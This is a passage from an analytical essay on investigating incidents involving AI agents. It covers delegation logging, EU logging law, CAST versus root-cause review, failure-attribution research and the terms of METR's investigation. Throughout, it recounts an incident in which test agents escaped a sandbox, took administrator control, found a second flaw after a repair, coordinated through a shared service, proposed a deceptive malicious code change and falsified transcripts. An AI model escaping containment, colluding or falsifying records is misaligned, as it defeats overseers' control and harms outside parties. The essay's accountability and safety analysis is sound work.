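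A restart needs a fuller record, because someone is approving the whole activity again. Whoever approved OpenAI's restart on July 7 may not have known about the message board and so couldn't have listed it as an open problem. But they could have listed the earlier alerts they had read and the teams they had asked. A reviewer could then tell whether they had asked the research staff and got no answer, or had never asked.

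Alerts that people close without acting are worth keeping because their meaning can change. If someone at OpenAI saw the agents' failed attempts on July 6 to get through the rebuilt package service and closed the matter, the reason they gave would show how they interpreted the failures. The reasons people gave for closing past alerts are also the main evidence for the kind of drift Vaughan described.

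The record should include warnings from people as well as from software. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Yan and colleagues in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. The share may differ for agents, but a company that keeps only its monitors' alerts will probably have no record of the first warning in many cases. The two OpenAI employees who worried about unmonitored tests emailed executives, and no monitor would have logged those emails.

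Written reasons can be unreliable. People may write defensively if they expect a reviewer to read their reasons, and the stated reason may not be the real one. A compulsory box for reasons can also soon fill with "looks fine". It makes sense to require reasons only for a few important decisions, such as granting authority, overriding a warning or restarting. Even a poor entry records who decided, when, and which documents they had open.

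### Which grant each action used

A company may have good records of its agents' actions and of its decisions and still be unable to connect them. Mishra and Sharad (2026) analyze this problem in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*. They use "delegation" for a lasting grant of authority from a person or service to an agent. One delegation can cover many actions in several tools, and an agent may work under several delegations at once.

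In one example, an agent reads a document, searches a sales channel in Slack, reads a second document, posts a draft summary in Slack and edits a report, all within a short time. These actions might belong to one task, to a document task and a Slack task, or to five unrelated tasks. Even if the reviewer knows that the agent used exactly two grants, and only one of them for each action, there are 2⁵ − 2 = 30 ways to match the five actions to the grants.

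Let *E* be the set of actions, *D* the set of delegations, and *R* ⊆ *D* × *E* the relation that pairs each delegation with the actions it authorized. An ordinary log contains *E*, some details of each action, and links showing which action triggered which, but not *R*. Two different versions of *R* can therefore produce the same log, and the log alone is not enough to tell them apart. This holds unless the logged details already identify the delegation, as they do when an agent has only ever had one.

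Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway, software between the agent and its tools that attaches a delegation identifier to every action as it happens. The gateway issues the identifiers itself and ties them to an authenticated person or service, so an agent can't simply claim to be acting under someone's authority. If an action arrives without a delegation, the gateway records the delegation as unknown.

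When an agent passes work to another agent, the new delegation gets its own identifier and a reference to its parent. This chain of references is the delegation's lineage. An investigator can follow it upward to the person who first granted the authority, and downward to everything that agents did under that grant, including work by agents the person had never heard of. A session number can't replace the lineage, because retries and new agents start new sessions.

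Mishra and Sharad tested the alternatives on simulated work. Grouping actions by the links between them recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's actions when an agent read from several tools in parallel, and 4% when it often retried. A method that also used time, user and tool usually recovered all of them, but this measure does not count actions wrongly included from other delegations. The gateway method, by construction, recovered every action that passed through the gateway. The simulation is therefore evidence that the alternatives are weak, but it does not show that a real company could get complete records from a gateway.

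The overhead seems modest. In a small trial with real tool calls, the extra information added 247 bytes to a 341-byte log entry and less than 0.3 milliseconds to at least 95% of calls. Mishra and Sharad expect higher overhead in large deployments.

### A test for growth without a grant

With these records, a company can check whether an agent has started doing new kinds of things without new authority. For a delegation *d*, Mishra and Sharad define an envelope:

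Env(*d*) = the set of all combinations of tool type, action, resource type and sensitivity that occur under *d* or its descendants.

They call it drift when Env(*d*) grows in a way the company monitors, such as a first write or a more sensitive resource, and the lineage contains no new grant or approval to match. For example, a user asks an agent to summarize fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads the sales file and searches customer records, which is plausible. It then reads an employee pay table and shares a detailed breakdown in a broad Slack channel. Nobody widened its authority, so the test flags the delegation. A person still has to find out whether the cause was an attack, a vague instruction or harmless initiative.

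To apply the test to the invoice example, suppose the tax component went live on a Monday and the discount component the following Wednesday. Seven entries in the records would show the combination of the two.

| Entry | Event | Authority | What the person deciding saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finance lead lets the tax component change the amount field | Finance lead, no end date | Tests of the tax component alone, and no list of programs that read the field |
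| 2 | Purchasing lead lets the discount component change the amount field | Purchasing lead, no end date | Tests of the discount component alone |
| 3 | Tax component changes $11,000 to $10,300 | Entry 1 | No person involved |
| 4 | Discount component changes $10,300 to $9,900 | Entry 2 | No person involved |
| 5 | Router compares $9,900 with the $10,000 limit and picks the manager | Company's routing rule | No person involved |
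| 6 | Manager approves | Company's routing rule | Order, delivery note and the amount of $9,900, but not the original total or the contract |
| 7 | Agent pays the supplier | Entry 6 | No person involved |

Entries 3 to 5 show that two components changed the number before a financial control read it. Entries 1 and 2 show that neither lead had seen the components working together. If the company also keeps a list of the fields its controls read, entries 1 and 2 are enough to reveal the risk before any invoice arrives.

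The drift test would not flag this payment. It ignores amounts, so an $11,000 invoice that two components have reduced to $9,900 looks the same as any other invoice that goes to the manager. Adding amounts to the envelope would not solve the whole problem, because the test flags only growth that nobody approved. Each component did add something new to the workflow when it went live, but entries 1 and 2 are the grants that approved those additions.

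It would work somewhat better for the payment agent whose limits loosened over several months. Nobody approved that agent for refunds, so the first refund would stand out if the log classified refunds separately from supplier payments. The more dangerous permission, to edit suppliers' bank details, would not stand out, because IT had granted it.

The test is therefore good at finding agents that exceed their authority but poor at finding grants that combine badly. To find those, someone has to search the grants themselves, looking, for example, for any two that let different components change a field that a control depends on.

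### Too much to read, and too private to keep

A large incident can leave investigators with a great deal to read. In their investigation for METR, Wijk and colleagues had 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They spent six days at OpenAI, so they left much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

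Those agents made mistakes that people did not notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One analysis did not make clear that an agent's proposed change to Hugging Face's code was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could by hand, and say they could not have done the investigation in the time they had without AI help.

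Decision records are tiny compared with the agents' transcripts. A person could read the reasons for every restart in a year in one afternoon, which is a good argument for keeping the records separate.

Complete logs also contain customers' messages, personal data and trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping them for a limited period by default, and longer if an investigation begins or if the agents handle money or other sensitive matters. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers have nothing stored.

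Short retention periods work only if someone notices a problem quickly. OpenAI's security team documented the Medicare breach 54 days after it happened. Under a 30-day rule, the logs would have been gone by then unless an earlier alert had preserved them. Removing names before storage allows longer retention, but Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from such data.

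Mishra and Sharad's gateway avoids much of the privacy problem because it does not need to store the content of messages or files. Their drift test therefore has no access to the invoice amounts. A reasonable compromise would be to store content only for the few fields that a control reads, such as an invoice's original total.

### Missing and falsified records

The evidence may also be spread across companies. After the PocketOS deletion, an investigator might have needed records from PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway, none of which had all the relevant information. Sidhu and colleagues point out that no single organization can see every sign of harm when the signs are split between developers, cloud providers and the businesses that build on their models. A deployer's gateway can also miss evidence, because it records only what passes through it. If an agent finds another route, as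 OpenAI's agents did, the gateway has no record of what the agent did there.

Agents can also tamper with records. Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents had falsified parts of just over 7% of the transcripts they examined. The cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot. They looked for subtler falsification and found none, but acknowledge that a transcript might not reveal sufficiently ambitious tampering. The message board data could also have been altered, because OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had gained control of some of the company's own systems. Wijk and colleagues think substantial changes are unlikely but could not rule them out.

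Ordinary gaps were more common than falsification. Most of the transcripts lacked small parts of the agent's activity, partly because of technical resets. They also had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct those times and checked their method against 20 exact ones from OpenAI. Such gaps make it harder to tell whether an agent acted before or after a person gave approval.

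These problems would probably not change the main account of the Hugging Face attack, which rests on many transcripts and messages. They matter much more when a judgment about one person depends on a single line. Investigators should therefore prefer records made outside the agent's reach and check important entries against a second source, such as the logs of the service the agent used. Mishra and Sharad similarly distinguish what the gateway establishes itself from what an agent reports, which they treat as an untrusted hint.

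### EU law and the logging standard

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those that help employers choose job applicants and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and generally for at least six months. Under Article 18, providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

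These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated July 8, amended the Act, and cites late technical standards as one source of difficulty for companies. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated on October 21, 2026, the rules now apply from these dates:

- **December 2, 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring. This is 16 months later than originally planned.
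- **August 2, 2028** for high-risk AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, a delay of one year.

According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendments, the European Commission must add the Act's log-keeping duty, among others, to the separate rules for machinery.

Paying supplier invoices is not one of the listed high-risk uses, and even when the duties apply, they will cover only part of what a reviewer of partial approvals needs. Article 12 mainly covers events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. It specifically requires logs to identify the people who checked a result only for certain systems that use faces or other physical features to recognize people at a distance. It does not expressly require a company to record why someone approved a change or restarted a system. Six months of activity logs may also be too short to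 reveal limits that loosened gradually, unless the company keeps its grants of authority longer than those logs.

Standards are meant to fill in the technical details, and a company that follows a harmonized EU standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. The main international document is ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, which describes common capabilities and requirements for logging events, and a model for organizing the information. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had just reached the final draft stage. CEN-CENELEC's listing for the draft European version, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), gives a planned publication date of June 2027.

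The European standards bodies are also preparing a separate logging standard for the AI Act. They submitted the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), to their members for comment in May. The German engineering association VDE lists the draft's topics, which include choosing events to log, monitoring by deployers and monitoring after a system goes on the market, but not the reasons for human decisions. European Parliament Research reports that by October 2026 the only harmonized standard published for high-risk systems was on quality management.

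## How to review an incident that has no decisive mistake

Even with good records, an investigator has to decide what to look for. Many reviews look for a root cause, the one fault that led to everything else. That works well when a single fault explains most of the harm, as when Replit kept its customers' development and live databases together. When the harm came from several reasonable decisions, investigators will usually still name a culprit, because they keep looking until they find one.

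### How a root-cause review goes wrong

In one popular technique, the "five whys", investigators ask why something happened and then ask why again about each answer. For the invoice that went to the wrong approver, the first answer is that a manager approved it. The second is that the router received an amount of $9,900 and therefore sent the invoice to a manager. The third question, why the amount was $9,900, has two correct answers, because the tax component had subtracted $700 and the discount component $400. The investigation will end at the finance team or the purchasing team, depending on whether the investigator follows up the tax or the discount.

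HPOG's *Investigation Toolkit*, guidance from an oil and gas industry group, combines the five whys with questions about what people did and did not know, and why their behavior made sense at the time. Either investigator might discover by asking those questions that neither team had known about the other's change.

MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* list "root cause seduction" first among the common traps. According to the slides, believing in a root cause gives people an illusion of control. They usually blame operator error or a technical failure, fix that, and then have the same accident again. OpenAI's repair in early July had a similar result. Responders blocked the flaw that agents had used to take over the package service, but less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents had reached the internet through a different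 flaw.

Dekker's *The Field Guide* (2017), a handbook on human error, argues that accidents have no root or primary cause because, as Woods and Cook also conclude, several factors combine to produce them. Hollnagel and Macleod, in *The imperfections of accident analysis*, add that people determine causes through a social process that can never be entirely unbiased. Some explanations are still better than others. A simple test can show that the invoice would have gone to a director without the discount, but not that the discount is more of a root cause than the tax.

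### Asking an AI model to name the culprit

In research on automated failure attribution, an AI model reads the log of a failed run by a team of agents and names the agent and the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used benchmark for this task, Who&When, with 184 failed runs from 127 systems.

They define the culprit as the earliest decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the failed run succeed. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if run *τ* failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let *τ*⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the run that results when a correct action replaces agent *i*'s mistake at step *t*, with earlier steps unchanged and later ones adjusted to follow correctly from the change. The mistake is a decisive error if *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0.

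The invoice case has no decisive mistake under this definition, because neither subtraction was a mistake. If an investigator drops the requirement that there be a mistake and asks only which change would have sent the invoice to a director, the answer depends on the amounts.

| | Tax $700, discount $400 | Tax $1,100, discount $1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Approver without the tax component | Director | Manager |
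| Approver without the discount component | Director | Manager |
| Approver without either | Director | Director |
| Culprit under the earliest-step rule | Tax component | None |
| Smallest repair | Either component | Both components |
| Degree of responsibility of each | 1 | ½ |

With the smaller amounts, the rule selects the tax component only because it ran first. With the larger amounts, it selects nothing, although the two components together caused the problem.

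The last two rows come from methods that allow several causes. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), which studies losses by financial agents, looks for the smallest set of messages that would remove the loss if all of them were repaired. It counts both infrastructure faults and the agents' decisions as causes. *AUDITA* (2026) gives each cause a degree of responsibility, 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this cause made the difference. These degrees need not add up to one. They measure only causation, not blame, so a component that did exactly what its owners asked can still get the maximum.

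*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) also predicts a set of contributing steps, because fixing one step at a time misses failures that several steps contributed to. But it includes only erroneous steps, so it too would identify none in the invoice workflow.

Even where agents did make mistakes, experts often disagree about which one mattered. The three experts who labeled the Who&When benchmark spent about 84 hours on it, or nearly half an hour per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed the doubtful cases until everyone agreed, so the single correct answer partly reflects negotiation. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes another benchmark, which keeps the disagreements among three experts who marked 289 logs independently. In up to about 60% of cases, they disagreed about which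 step caused the failure. In one example, the verdict depends on whether the analyst thinks the agents should have started by searching the web or by writing code.

AI models have improved at the task but still often miss the official answer. In 2025 the best results were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave newer models the logs with plain instructions. The best scores for naming the step were 52.4% on short logs (nine steps on average) and 39.3% on long ones (29 steps on average). The percentages suggest that there were only 28 long logs, so 39.3% would mean 11 correct answers.

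Better methods trace how an error spreads. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which later steps used the results of earlier ones. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings, but a second agent overlooked a film in it, so the final answer was wrong. The method correctly attributed the error to the second agent. It identified the right step in up to 52.7% of all 184 runs and the right agent in up to 72.3%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also traces errors through the run, including errors that persist because agents are stuck in a loop.

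In and colleagues argue that the low scores reflect the assumption of a single cause more than any weakness in the models. Deng and colleagues' results on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, support this. Its creators planted errors in the runs, so there is a known error to find. A model that simply read the whole log named the right step in 69.7% of those runs, compared with 17.9% of the original ones. The two collections differ in other ways, and the newer one sometimes accepts more than one answer, but one would expect a gap like this if models can find a single error fairly well when there is one.

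Zheng and colleagues suggest instead that models may contain information about the faulty step that is missing from their answers. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models, and these located the faulty step much more often than the models' answers did. For one model on short logs, the classifier was right 47.6% of the time and the model's answers 14.3%. But the classifiers were trained on the benchmark's labels, so they may also have learned the habits of the people who wrote them.

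Looking for one decisive error has practical value. *DCFA* (2026) defends that error as the most practical point to repair, and when Deng and colleagues used their diagnoses to improve agents' instructions, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the standard process. But the easiest place to make a repair is not necessarily where anyone erred. These methods also search only the record of a run, so they would miss the person who restarted OpenAI's tests on July 7, who does not appear in any agent's log.

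### Safety as a matter of control

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. A safe system keeps its behavior within certain limits, and what Leveson calls a controller has to enforce each limit. Controllers include software, operators, managers and regulators. A controller acts on a process, receives feedback about it and relies on a model of the process's current state. For a person, that model is what they believe is going on.

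Control can fail even when every part works. The manager who approved the invoice believed it was below the limit, because the only feedback was a screen showing $9,900. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies Leveson's ideas to AI and explains that these ideas cover hazards from interactions between components as well as failures of governance and organization.

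Leveson's method for investigating accidents is called CAST, for Causal Analysis based on System Theory. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists earlier investigations that used it, including studies of the Boeing 737 MAX, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis. It has five parts:

1. Investigators collect the facts. They define the loss, the hazard that led to it and the limit that should have prevented it, and describe the events without judging anyone.
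2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who was supposed to control what, by which actions and with what feedback. It extends up to senior management and, where relevant, regulators.
3. They examine each controller. They ask what it was responsible for, what it did or failed to do, what it took to be true, and why its actions made sense at the time.
4. They look for weaknesses in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication, commercial pressure or changes that nobody reviewed.
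5. They recommend changes, assign them to people and arrange to check whether they worked.

In the third part, investigators distinguish several kinds of unsafe control. A controller may fail to act, do something harmful, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. Each needs a different repair, which is easy to overlook if the finding is only "human error".

CAST takes a lot of work, and Hollnagel and Macleod's warning about bias applies here too, because investigators still have to decide how much to include in the control structure diagram. A company can save time by drawing the diagram before anything goes wrong, as part of STPA, Leveson's companion method for finding hazards. After an incident, investigators can then compare the diagram with how people really worked.

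### Three decisions at OpenAI

In the Hugging Face incident, the loss was the break-in, and the hazard was that agents under test could reach systems outside their sandbox. The table applies the third part of CAST to three decisions by OpenAI's staff. The last column is partly conjecture, because OpenAI has given few of the staff's reasons.

| Decision | Control one would expect | Missing information | Why it may have made sense |
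|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet, and the leaders responsible for incidents do not hear of the messages | A report to those leaders | Apparently, a list of behaviors that staff had to report | A request for a missing file looks harmless |
| June 27: on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | A pause until the evaluation team explained the activity | Apparently, that agents had taken administrator control the day before | The activity came from an authorized hacking test |
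| July 7: tests resume | A check that agents could no longer leave the sandbox | Probably, what staff had seen in May and June | Staff had closed the known flaw and withdrawn the shared credential |

In May, feedback did not reach the people who could have acted on it. In June, the on-call staff had most of the feedback they needed, but no one took the control action. In July, someone allowed the tests to resume too early. A rule about reporting would have helped with the May decision but might have changed nothing about the June one, which lacked a presumption in favor of stopping.

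CAST also requires investigators to look further up the diagram. According to OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders assesses whether safeguards are adequate, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees safety and security practices. An investigator would ask whether either body knew that these tests ran without reasoning monitors. The executives who received employees' warnings about monitoring belong in the same part of the diagram, and feedback does seem to have reached them.

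Looking for controls can also reveal that two of them conflict. OpenAI lists "insufficient attribution" of a model's network actions among the risks that its restrictions were meant to address. But it gave many workloads the same credential for the package service, which makes it harder to tell which workload did what. An investigator looking for a broken part could easily miss this conflict, because the credential worked as intended.

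OpenAI gives a narrower explanation in its report, attributing the agents' misconduct to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. All three concern the agents and their tasks. OpenAI leaves out the missing monitors, the advice in June and the restart, although the July tests could not have happened without the restart. However, it offers this as an explanation of the models' behavior, and says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Until it publishes that review, a large part of the explanation is missing.

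CAST collects much of what a reviewer needs to judge whether these decisions were locally reasonable. It does not determine whether any of them was an error, because bad decisions can also make sense at the time.

### Methods for examining agents

Ezell and colleagues propose sorting the causes of an incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors include training and built-in instructions, and contextual factors include the task and the available tools. Cognitive errors are observable flaws in how an agent takes in information, interprets it, decides or acts. The term does not imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.

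In the Hugging Face attack, training that sometimes rewarded probing was a system factor, and the impossible tasks were a contextual one. The agent that took another agent's "GO" as authorization made a cognitive error. Each category calls for a different remedy and different evidence. An investigator who suspects a misunderstanding would read the agent's reasoning, while one who suspects the training would ask for the change logs.

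Ezell and colleagues' method is more specific than CAST about what can go wrong inside an agent, but it has no obvious place for the on-call staff. This gap is a little surprising because the method draws on the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), an aviation method with separate levels for supervision and organizational influences. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists HFACS and CAST among four widely used methods for analyzing accidents as products of whole systems. For an agent deployment, it makes sense to use Ezell and colleagues' categories for the agents and CAST for everything around them.

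### Blameless review

Software companies already have their own method, the blameless postmortem, which Google's engineers described in their 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*. After an outage, staff write down what happened, what contributed to it and what they will change. They assume that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had, mainly because engineers who expect punishment will leave out the details that others most need to know.

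CAST postpones blame for a similar reason, but it usually covers more than a postmortem does. The team that runs a service tends to write its postmortem within days, so the review often covers only that team's work. For example, OpenAI's quick repair of its package service in early July could have passed such a review.

The most serious objection is that blamelessness protects leaders along with everyone else. An on-call engineer works with the information others provide, while executives help decide what information people get, which tests have monitors and how much time there is. Reviewers who assume that everyone did the right thing cannot conclude that an executive was wrong to put a release date ahead of a warning. Commercial pressure then appears in the findings as a feature of the system, as if nobody had applied it. *Unsafe at any AUC* generally favors explaining accidents through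 whole systems, but it also reports that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities for the 737 MAX, and some people at Boeing must have made those decisions.

Dekker's *Just Culture* argues that accountability does not have to mean punishment. In a retributive review, reviewers ask which rule someone broke, how serious the breach was and what that person deserves. Dekker prefers a restorative review, in which they ask who was hurt, what those people need and who is obliged to provide it. Leaders are still accountable in such a review, because they usually have the money and authority to meet the largest obligations. Dekker also doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between honest mistakes and culpable ones, and asks who gets to draw it. Executives who draw it themselves are unlikely to classify their own mistakes as culpable.

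This answers only part of the objection. Executives who had to explain to Hugging Face, and to their own staff, why the tests had no reasoning monitors would be more accountable than they are in a report that mentions no individual decisions. But the staff who normally run postmortems cannot make executives explain themselves, so someone else has to be able to. A company could keep its ordinary reviews blameless and have its board, or an outsider, examine senior managers' decisions. It should also keep discipline separate from learning reviews, since people will stop being frank if what they say there ends up in their personnel files.

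### Reporting near misses

Protection from blame can be especially useful before anyone has been hurt. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send confidential reports of near misses and unsafe conditions to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, generally does not penalize people for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days, though this protection excludes crimes and accidents. People trust the system partly because the agency that reads their reports cannot punish them.

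OpenAI's sighting in late May could have made a good near-miss report. A team member who was unsure what the agents' messages meant could have described them without accusing a colleague. Someone who read reports from both teams would then have had to connect that report with what the on-call staff found in June.

AI companies would probably receive too many reports to investigate them all, because agents do odd things constantly. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) advises energy companies to decide which near misses warrant investigation. AI companies could sensibly prioritize any case in which an agent crossed a boundary or communicated with another agent without permission, even if the result was harmless.

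Voluntary reports cannot establish how often something happens, because people choose what to report. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues found no dedicated, secure infrastructure for AI incident reports that include sensitive details such as an agent's reasoning.

### The terms of METR's investigation

A company that investigates itself decides which questions to ask. OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face incident, but on terms that left most of the human decisions out. According to Wijk and colleagues, the main terms were these:

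- **Time:** The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total. The first plan was for two.
- **Period:** OpenAI chose the dates, June 26 to July 13. That left out the sighting in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19.
- **Questions:** Both sides agreed on seven questions about the models and their behavior. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed.
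- **Exclusions:** The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs.
- **Redaction:** OpenAI could remove any non-public information. It allowed only 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100.
- **Money:** METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

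Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement. They consider it very valuable to bring in independent researchers early. They praise OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and answering questions. They say that, except where their report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice.

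Those extra visits improved the report. Until the third, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project, when it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many of the others. But this also supports the case against the arrangement, because the mistake might have gone uncorrected if OpenAI had not chosen to extend the invitation.

METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They stand by their conclusions, but this concern influenced some of their judgments during drafting, editing and redaction, and readers cannot tell which passages it affected.

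Another reason for doubt is that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack and was supplied by the company under investigation. They noticed no lies in its work but were not confident that they would have detected them.

The broad account of what the agents did is still probably sound. OpenAI's report mostly agrees with it, but that is weaker support than it seems because OpenAI drew on METR's findings. The investigation provides very little evidence about whether OpenAI's staff erred, because nobody asked the investigators to address that question.

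METR had asked for much more the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. It proposed that AI companies log incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

| What METR proposed | What its investigators had at OpenAI |
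|---|---|
| Running all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most of them with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searching training data for similar incidents | Excluded, like all questions about how the behavior arose in training |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days |

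OpenAI set one of these limits for security reasons. After the incident, it deactivated and encrypted the research model, and it told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either.

METR uses "root cause" mainly to mean the conditions in training and deployment that produced an agent's motives. These are worth investigating, and experiments can help identify them. For example, researchers could remove part of the training data and see whether the behavior disappears. But the proposal is much less specific about why people kept the tests running. An investigation could meet every demand in the table without explaining this, unless the investigators also had the right to question managers about their decisions.

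### The comparison with air-accident investigation

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents. It is independent of both the airlines and the regulator. The law lets it inspect wreckage and records and compel people to testify, so it doesn't need permission to investigate. Airlines and manufacturers supply experts and help establish the facts, but the board writes the analysis itself. It can recommend changes but cannot impose them, and the law bars people from using its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

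| | METR at OpenAI | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that an investigation takes place? | The company | The board, under federal law |
| Who sets the scope? | The company chose the dates, and both sides agreed on the questions | The board |
| Can investigators compel evidence? | No | Yes |
| Can the company remove material from the report? | Yes, if it is not public | No, although the law protects some information, such as trade secrets |
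| Does the investigation cover management? | No | It can |

The board also has weaknesses. It relies on the companies involved for technical knowledge, as a board for AI incidents would. The law requires it to determine a "probable cause", which can encourage investigators to look for a single culprit, although its reports often also list contributing factors. Full investigations commonly take a year or more, by which time an AI company may have replaced the model several times, so an AI board would need to publish early findings within weeks.

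Ezell and colleagues make a similar case for public authority. Governments can require companies to hand over information and use sound methods, whereas companies have little incentive to share their findings. But regulators may lack the expertise to analyze AI incidents in depth, and the public can't easily check a confidential investigation. Ezell and colleagues therefore want ways to release part of the data, or at least regular reports on trends. A standing body could hire groups like METR for the technical work, which would make those groups less dependent on the goodwill of the companies they examine.

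### What the review should produce

A review of an incident with no decisive mistake should end with a list of the interactions that contributed to the harm. Each interaction needs an owner, a change to make, and a test that could show the change didn't work.

| Interaction | Owner | Change | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two components alter the amount that a financial control reads | Finance chief | The router reads the original total | Send invoices just above $10,000, with tax and discounts, through the finished workflow and check that each reaches a director |
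| Agents under test can write to a service they share | Head of research infrastructure | Each agent gets separate storage | Let two test agents try to exchange a message by any route they can find |
| Research and security staff each know something relevant to a restart | Person who approves restarts | Both teams report before work resumes | In a drill, give one team an invented warning and see whether it reaches that person |

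Naming an owner gives one person the duty to ask, the next time someone changes one of the parts, what else the change affects, and the authority to delay it. It doesn't mean that this person caused the incident.

The review should assess people's decisions separately. For each important decision, it should state what the person knew, what they could have found out, and whether competent peers would have acted the same way. "Cannot tell" is an acceptable finding if the report names the missing evidence and who holds it. Investigators should also state what they were not allowed to examine, so that readers don't assume they found no problems there.

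OpenAI has tested some of its own remedies. In preliminary experiments after the incident, models working on ExploitGym tasks compromised outside infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the software and instructions from OpenAI's products. This is good evidence that the same model behaves better under different conditions. It does not show that the new isolation would hold against an agent that tried to escape, or that staff would stop a run after an alert. OpenAI plans regular automated attacks on its controls, which would test the isolation, but it would also have to run unannounced drills, preferably on a weekend, to test the staff.

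A fix can pass these tests and later stop working. OpenAI notes that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. The owner should therefore repeat the tests whenever one of the parts changes, even if the change looks minor.

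## Who is responsible when each person acted reasonably

Investigators may conclude that everyone whose decisions they examined acted as a competent peer would have. The people harmed will still want to know who is responsible. Philosophers and political theorists argued about such cases long before AI agents existed, mostly cases involving governments, committees and companies.

### Many hands

Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. The usual answers were to blame whoever was at the top or the whole group. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility, and preferred to examine each person's own part.

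In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computers, describing it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were developers dismissing bugs as unavoidable, people blaming the computer, and companies owning software without being liable for it. Calling an AI agent "rogue" is a recent example of blaming the computer. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited her argument for machine learning in 2022.

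The question is difficult partly because "responsible" has several meanings. People are causally responsible for a harm if what they did helped to bring it about. They are morally responsible if others can fairly blame them for it. They have forward-looking responsibility if it is their job to prevent the harm or put it right. In the invoice example, the tax team is causally responsible because its component helped bring the amount below the limit. Its moral responsibility depends on what it knew and what it ought to have checked. The finance chief may be responsible for repairing the workflow without having done anything wrong. A company that "takes responsibility" after an incident may be promising repairs without admitting fault.

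Thompson (2017) sets out two tests for moral responsibility in *Designing Responsibility*. The person's act or omission must have been a cause of the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

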